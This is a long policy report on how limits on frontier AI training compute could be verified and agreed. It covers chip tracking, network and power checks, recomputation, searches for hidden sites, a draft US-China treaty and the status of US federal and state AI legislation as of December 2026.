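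An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software collects data on the customer's servers and sends them to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location partly by communication delays.

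Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips of all makes, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million, citing Epoch AI. Nvidia has given no timetable for the new requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers that do not comply. A government that relied on the software would depend on Nvidia to report evidence against its own customers.

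### Finding out who uses the chips

Megaspeed reportedly rented much of its equipment to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, so location checks would not have settled the case. A Chinese developer could use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by requiring suppliers and data centres to find out who their customers are.

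Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot stay below the threshold by spreading its chips across several buildings.

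At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP but only 39 days to reach 10^24. The threshold would therefore work much better for checking the higher cap than the lower one.

Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

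These checks can show who a customer says it is and how many chips it rents. They depend on the data centre's honesty, and they do not give the government a log of what each customer runs. A provider cannot see how much computing power its customer rents from others, so someone would need to combine reports from different providers to check a limit on total training compute.

Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Comparing the two figures would be a useful check. For example, a site that declared 1,600 H100s but drew 5 MW would be using more power than those chips should need.

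### Telling training from ordinary use

Once a verifier knows where the chips are, it has to find out what they are doing. Network traffic can help, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights. Chips that serve customers mostly send short pieces of text. For a model of 500 billion weights, with two bytes for each correction, a full set of corrections is

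500 billion × 2 bytes = 1 terabyte.

If 128 H100s ran the same model for customers at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would produce about 50,000 tokens a second, or roughly 200 kilobytes of text. A connection ten times that fast could easily carry the text to customers, but sending one full set of corrections over it would take almost six days.

Scher and Thiergart think this difference could support a practical limit. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow connection to the outside. They would not need to see the developer's code, and the method would probably need only small changes to existing technology. However, inspectors would need physical access to make sure nobody added a faster connection.

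The limit works much better with a high cap. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but could reach 10^24 in seven and a half months. Reinforcement learning is another problem because the model's attempts at tasks look much like answers to customers, so a verifier could not rely on traffic alone to detect such training.

Power readings are a weaker guide to what chips are running. Scher and Thiergart expect that workloads will be difficult to tell apart by their power use if a government is trying to disguise them, though temporary access to the code would help by letting inspectors learn what each kind of workload looks like in the readings.

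### Security features and older chips

A chip could report on its own work instead. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only approved software, and confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can confirm which code is running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most complete picture of a chip's activity. But manufacturers designed them mainly to protect customers from hackers. A verifier would have to rely on them even when the chip's owner, and perhaps the government of the country where the chip was made, wanted to mislead it.

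Devices could instead be placed outside the chip. A network tap would copy the data that chips exchange so that a secure computer could compare them with the declared work. Other proposals put a secure processor next to the chip, in a case that disables it if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one such design could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed designing suitable taps and cases among the unsolved problems.

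Millions of older chips lack the features that the best checks would need. According to TecnoAndroid, for example, Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper-generation chips such as the H100, but can cryptographically confirm that hardware is genuine only on the two later generations. External devices could check some older chips. Inspectors could keep the rest in monitored buildings or make sure they stay switched off. Baker and colleagues think some insecure chips may need replacing.

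### Adding up the work and repeating samples

A verifier can also work backwards from how much a data centre could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and keeps a log of every job. In 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours available. Inspectors confirm the purpose of 95 per cent of them, which leaves 360,000 unexplained. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the unexplained time could hide

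360,000 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the same gap appeared every month, the unexplained hours would be enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP within two months and one of 10^25 FLOP within 19. The verifier must therefore add up unexplained hours over the whole life of an agreement, and a lower cap requires more accurate records. The verifier also has to estimate how efficiently each declared job should have run, because a chip running approved work might have had spare capacity. Power meters can help check this.

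A verifier could repeat parts of a declared training run to confirm that it took place as described. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. The verifier would pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the weights saved at the end.

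Suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 such intervals and the developer has misdescribed 5 per cent of them. If the verifier repeats 60, the chance of catching at least one false interval is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

Repeating 60 intervals takes only 0.6 per cent of the original compute, and a cluster of 160 H100s could do it in 11 days. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false, the same sample would have a 45 per cent chance of catching one, and the verifier would have to repeat about 300 intervals to bring that chance back to 95 per cent.

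Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same answer, because chips can round numbers or order their additions differently. A verifier must allow for such differences without accepting a false record. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests that detect code or data designed to pass a partial check. A match also doesn't show what else the chips were doing, so verifiers must combine this method with the accounting of chip-hours.

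### Searching for undeclared sites

None of these methods can check chips that the verifier does not know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. But the data centres in its catalogue held only 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so a government could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten still think around a million chips may be unaccounted for, enough to fill about 600 sites of 1,600 H100s.

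Satellites can detect large data centres well. The paper cites a computer program that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of images, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. A 1.6 MW site falls within that range. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that satellites alone could enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

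Electricity records are similarly limited because they cannot show that a particular building is training AI. AI data centres often use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and telephone exchanges also use power steadily. There are also between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres of all kinds above 100 kW. A utility could still use its records to draw up a list of places to visit.

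Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not completely rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger sites would be hard to hide. If every new chip went into a monitored data centre, outsiders would only need to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### Training spread over several sites

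A verifier that looks only for one large data centre may miss a training run split across several smaller ones. Developers have commercial reasons to train this way, since a single site may not have enough power. Google said in 2023 that it had used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra. The following year, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. By the usual formula, that training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is well below the proposed caps but above the threshold at which MIRI's draft would require supervision.

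Training over slow connections usually means exchanging corrections less often or compressing them. Better ways to do this would also weaken the traffic limits described above. Scher and Thiergart therefore think it may be necessary to monitor relatively small data centres, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. If a register shows that one company controls chips at ten sites, the verifier can add up the computation done there without understanding how the sites communicate.

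### Keeping code and weights secret

Inspectors who repeat part of a training run need the developer's code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. One proposed solution is to run the check on a small cluster that both sides guard and that cannot send data out, so the verifier learns only whether the check passed. No such arrangement exists for frontier models, and existing chips may not be secure against a determined government.

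Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who counts chips and limits their connections learns much less about a model than one who reads its code. This is a reason to start with registers, cameras and traffic limits, and to add recomputation once both sides trust the equipment.

Monitoring devices could also be misused to steal secrets or to shut down a company's chips for political reasons. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action and would exempt small users. Exempting small users becomes harder as a cap falls, because a group of 160 chips could belong to a university or a medium-sized business.

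### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Employees can reveal a hidden data centre or a false log without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and suggest supplementing them with formal staff interviews and national intelligence work. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. These estimates are optimistic, because a secret project would choose loyal staff and could threaten them. They still suggest that whistleblowers, like satellites, are more likely to expose a large project than a small one.

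Someone who reports a violation can also tell inspectors where to look, what the project was for and who approved it. Intelligence agencies might learn the same things from intercepted messages, but a government might be unable to show this evidence to others without revealing its source.

### Checks that do not depend on compute

Some limits on pace concern how a developer uses a finished model, which counting chip-hours cannot show. According to Fist and colleagues, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to say whether a serious incident involved such use. Trahan's revised version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

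An auditor could check such reports against the company's own records. Access logs can show which models employees and agents used, when they began using them, and whether a required waiting period had ended. The logs can also show how many changes to the company's code came from a model, but they are weaker evidence of where the ideas came from.

The auditor would also have to know that the model it tested was the one in use. It could compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. If the company did not want to reveal the weights, a secure area of a chip could calculate both hashes and run the test. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could protect the process from a well-resourced government.

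Research on algorithms is the hardest activity to check because a new training method may begin as notes on a whiteboard and a few experiments on a handful of chips, far below any threshold discussed here. Auditors could interview researchers, read project records and look at what a company's specialists work on. These checks could show that a company had carried out a forbidden project, but they could not prove that nobody had done so.

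Tests of finished models could provide indirect evidence. If a verified run of 10^24 FLOP produced a model as capable as those that recently took 10^25, the developer would probably have found a much better method, distilled another model or used undeclared compute. The verifier would not know which, but it would have a specific reason to ask for the training data and research records.

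## Agreeing on limits between countries

Inspectors can count a company's chips or read its records only where a government lets them in. A limit in one country therefore does not stop developers in other countries, even though the dangers, such as AI agents that break into computer networks, cross borders easily.

### The argument from competition

Opponents of national limits argue that if one country holds back, another will build the same systems slightly later, perhaps with less care, and gain the economic and military power they bring. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

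Even Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that an open-ended American halt would gain only about six months, which is a strong argument against one. They expect a deal between the United States and China to last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

The argument is weaker against a delay shorter than the lead, or a limit that the rival shares. Whether a rival would share one depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose a country values the possible outcomes as follows, leaving aside any catastrophe:

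| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 20 |
| Country races | 100 | 50 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer 60 each to 50 each. Now suppose that a race by either country carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs both of them 1,000. The expected loss of 100 applies to every outcome except the one in which both hold back:

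| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | −80 |
| Country races | 0 | −50 |

The country now does best to copy its rival. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

60q − 80(1 − q) > −50(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the country needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. Below 4 per cent, racing is better however confident it is. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit of inspections, which can give each government more confidence in the other but cannot persuade a government to hold back if it thinks the danger is small.

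Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That gives China more reason to race and makes it riskier for the United States to hold back.

### The MIRI draft as a treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty. The United States and China would form its executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either council member could veto its decisions.

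The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, to approve medium-sized ones. A French university planning such a run would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, which may put off countries without a seat on the council.

Within 120 days, each country would have to gather every group of more than 16 H100 chips into declared sites open to inspectors. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The deadline looks unrealistic, because registering the smallest of these groups would take until the second year, according to a forecast in an appendix to the same paper.

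If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the other would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's procedure is modelled, has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under that rule, neither member of the draft's two-member council could block an inspection alone.

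The United States and China would still receive everything the technical body learned, and could use their own satellites and spies. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations likely to do banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. They cite a centre founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects, as a precedent for helping such people find other work.

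A country accused of a breach would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could order more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise members to sabotage AI projects by hacking, seize chips, or bomb data centres. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review each action.

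These measures could also be used against countries outside the treaty, which normally could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

Scher and colleagues argue that stating these threats openly would strengthen deterrence. The threats would be most credible against small countries. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could lead to nuclear war, so the treaty would be hardest to enforce against the two countries most able to break it. The legal basis for such strikes is also disputed, because many governments deny that the right of self-defence covers a danger that is still developing.

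### What arms control teaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the country says it is, and complete if the country has left nothing out. Before 1991 inspectors concentrated on declared material. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information so they can look for undeclared activity.

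The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. It took effect in 1975 with no system of verification, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, built a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

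Nuclear test treaties suggest starting with limits that governments can check. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but did not come into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. For AI, this favours starting with a high cap that only large, visible computing clusters could exceed, even though a lower cap might leave a wider margin of safety.

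The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways:

- **Speed.** The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of material ready for use in a bomb within about a month. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap within hours, so inspectors would need to monitor large sites all the time.
- **Copying.** Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. If someone copies a model's weights or a training method, the original is still there.
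- **Who gives something up.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI limit would have to restrain the two leading powers first.
- **How much failure is tolerable.** India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb, yet the treaty probably still reduced the number of nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues would regard a single superintelligence as a complete failure.

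The last difference matters less if the aim is to gain time. A treaty that delayed most developers by five years could be worthwhile even if somebody eventually broke it.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have mostly used international summits to discuss AI risks rather than to negotiate limits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summits came closest to a shared limit in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign.

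The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. It concentrated on investment and access to AI. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi a year later, focused on spreading AI's benefits.

The international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, changed in a similar way. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name and concentrating on how to test models. This is useful preparation for a treaty, because governments would struggle to agree on what a test result should trigger if they disagreed about how to run the test. But China is not a member, and the network cannot bind its members.

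### China's stated position

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. It also supports a UN-based institution to govern AI. But it opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that stop other countries from developing AI, a clear reference to American export controls.

China's July 2025 action plan calls for faster construction of data centres and computing capacity, and does not propose a cap on training. The Chinese government has said it is concerned about losing control of AI, which could support an agreement on safety. But it also wants more computing power and would probably be suspicious of a cap that left the United States ahead.

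### The incident channel and the dialogue

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November".

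The United States calls its talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls them the AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might assume that Washington had sent them. But the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that somebody has to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. VOA reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

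The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. This is a weakness on the American side, where no federal law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. A hotline would be of little use if the American official using it had not been told about the incident.

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi called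 for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. He may prefer a deal with China to a global agreement.

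It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due by November. Bessent had said earlier that month he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release, but the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting include no result on testing.

### How far away a training limit is

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their treaty, which gives a rough measure of progress.

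| Stage | Main steps | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First commitments | Leaders' declaration on responsible AI; promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Agreement on human involvement in military action, according to Bessent; no announced promise on cyberattacks |
| 2. Sharing information | Secure channel; yearly confidential reports; notice of large training runs | Channel agreed in principle; no announced reports or notices |
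| 3. Negotiating limits | Talks on training caps, chips and research; trials of verification | No announced negotiations |
| 4. Treaty | Limits and inspections take effect | None |

The governments have partly taken the first two steps, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on training. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as current relations allow. Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

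Chips are one of the main obstacles. The draft treaty would normally let members buy AI chips from one another, but American policy is becoming more restrictive. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions again on 16 November. Washington could offer to relax these controls in return for inspections, but it would have to trust the inspections enough to give up part of its lead.

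Advance notice of large training runs would be a much easier next step. The two governments would only need to choose a compute threshold and require their developers to report planned runs above it. Neither would have to slow down or admit foreign inspectors, and each would gain experience comparing the other's declarations with its own intelligence. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

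## Getting rules enacted and keeping them in force

A treaty on AI would need national laws to carry it out, and such laws have been hard to pass and sometimes easy to undo. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Biden signed it in October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | The legislature passed it in August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
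| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Most duties were due in August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK frontier AI bill | Labour promised it in 2024 | No bill published |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (US) | The House passed it in May 2025 | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
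| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Pending |
| Executive Order 14365 (US), against state AI laws | Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Cleared a House committee in early 2026 | Died in the state senate |
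| Connecticut SB 5 | Governor Lamont signed it in 2026 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature passed it in May 2026 | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Order on model reviews (US) | Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 | In force, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Draft published on 4 June 2026 | Its sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
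| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | In committee |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal published a framework on 1 October 2026 | Not introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft published on 2 December 2026 | Not introduced |
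| MONITOR Act | Schiff introduced it around the start of December 2026 | Pending |

Bills pending in Congress lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Biden's executive order

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The order's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers, but never finalized it.

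The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, without needing a vote in Congress. The safety institute survived, but the duty to report large training runs ended. The next president could revoke Trump's own order on model reviews just as quickly.

### California's two attempts

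Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote both of California's frontier bills. The state senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024, by 32 votes to 1. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. In August Wiener cut the bill's proposed state agency for frontier models and its criminal penalties for lying to that agency. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

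Newsom vetoed it anyway. He objected that it ignored small models and wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Developers had objected most to their possible liability for what others did with their models and to the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

SB 53 has neither that duty nor SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Early versions of SB 53 still required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, his plans for federal law include independently verified safety standards, which would restore some of what legislators cut from SB 53.

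### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities in both houses, after its sponsors removed the audit requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes as a condition of signing. These reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the act's only direct limit on releases.

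Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to punish the act's supporters. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target. Hochul signed the act the next month.

Illinois kept the audits that the other two states had dropped, but put off the first ones until 2028. The delay gives auditors time to build expertise, and gives Congress or the industry more than a year to overturn the requirement before any developer has to comply.

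### The first attempts to override state laws

Supporters of preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal one, say companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents say Congress would be abolishing the only binding American rules without replacing them. The first attempt came in May 2025, when the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and set no federal rules in their place. Republican governors and state attorneys general were among those who objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters then tried to put a similar measure into that year's defence bill and failed again.

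Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides some state rules.

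In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues in reply that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law. No court had settled the question by late November. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order.

The administration has had more success with pressure. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to the public. The suits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law from the start and had already agreed to delay it.

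In Utah, the administration stopped HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February the White House told the state senate majority leader that it was "unfixable", and it went no further. Fiefia says that he withdrew it and will bring it back (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In June, despite the White House's opposition to his bill, he unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

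### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

The Great American AI Act was the first serious attempt to offer federal frontier rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. For three years, the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption, warning that technology companies would use it in court to challenge other state laws.

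Accounts differed even on which laws it would override. The Washington Examiner wrote that it would leave the existing frontier laws alone. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The office also named a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The sponsors' account is the better guide to their intent, though a court would have had to interpret the text.

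When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. According to Trahan's office, this won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that it would still have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and that the sponsors had dropped the draft's whistleblower protections.

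Trahan's revision of 19 November goes much further, creating a federal floor that would void only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal act required developers to report incidents within ten days, a state deadline of three days would remain in force, but one of 15 days would not. A state law that required reports within three days, but only for incidents that killed someone, would be harder to judge. It would be stricter on speed but weaker on scope, so somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Courts could compare each requirement separately, or the act could name an official to decide, but developers would want to know which before the law took effect.

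Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of the revision was still unpublished on 29 November. Hashim and colleagues discussed the revision on 4 December but did not say that the full text had been published.

### What the industry wants

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says his aim is a harmonised national approach and preemption is only a means to it. A federal floor would give companies the same minimum in every state, but a developer would still have to follow the strictest state law on each point. Schruers argues that differences between state laws burden small businesses most. This argument is stronger for rules on everyday AI products than for frontier laws, which mostly apply to companies that can afford a compliance department.

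CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. If that revenue were half as large, the total saving would fall to about $320 billion. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few of those laws dealt with frontier AI.

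Anthropic supported SB 53, but according to Baker Botts, its leaked draft of a federal law would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These positions can be consistent, since a company might prefer a single federal law but support a state law while Congress does nothing. Critics object that Anthropic would give up the state rules in return for weak federal ones.

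### Congress after the elections

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November 2026 elections, and they will also control the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, has attracted more than two dozen House members who plan to help write and advance bills.

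| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Republican support | Obernolte led the July version but has not joined this one | Maloy | None |
| Main approach | Licensed private verifiers | Government testing and safety standards | Approval before release |
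| Effect on stronger state laws | They survive | They survive | They survive |
| Start | July version: minimum rules for safety frameworks within 180 days | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | No published date |

Two years ago, a federal frontier AI bill that left stronger state laws in place would have had little chance of Republican support. Maloy says she backs the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Beyer says the sponsors are still taking advice from experts and the relevant committees, so the December text may change a good deal before they introduce it.

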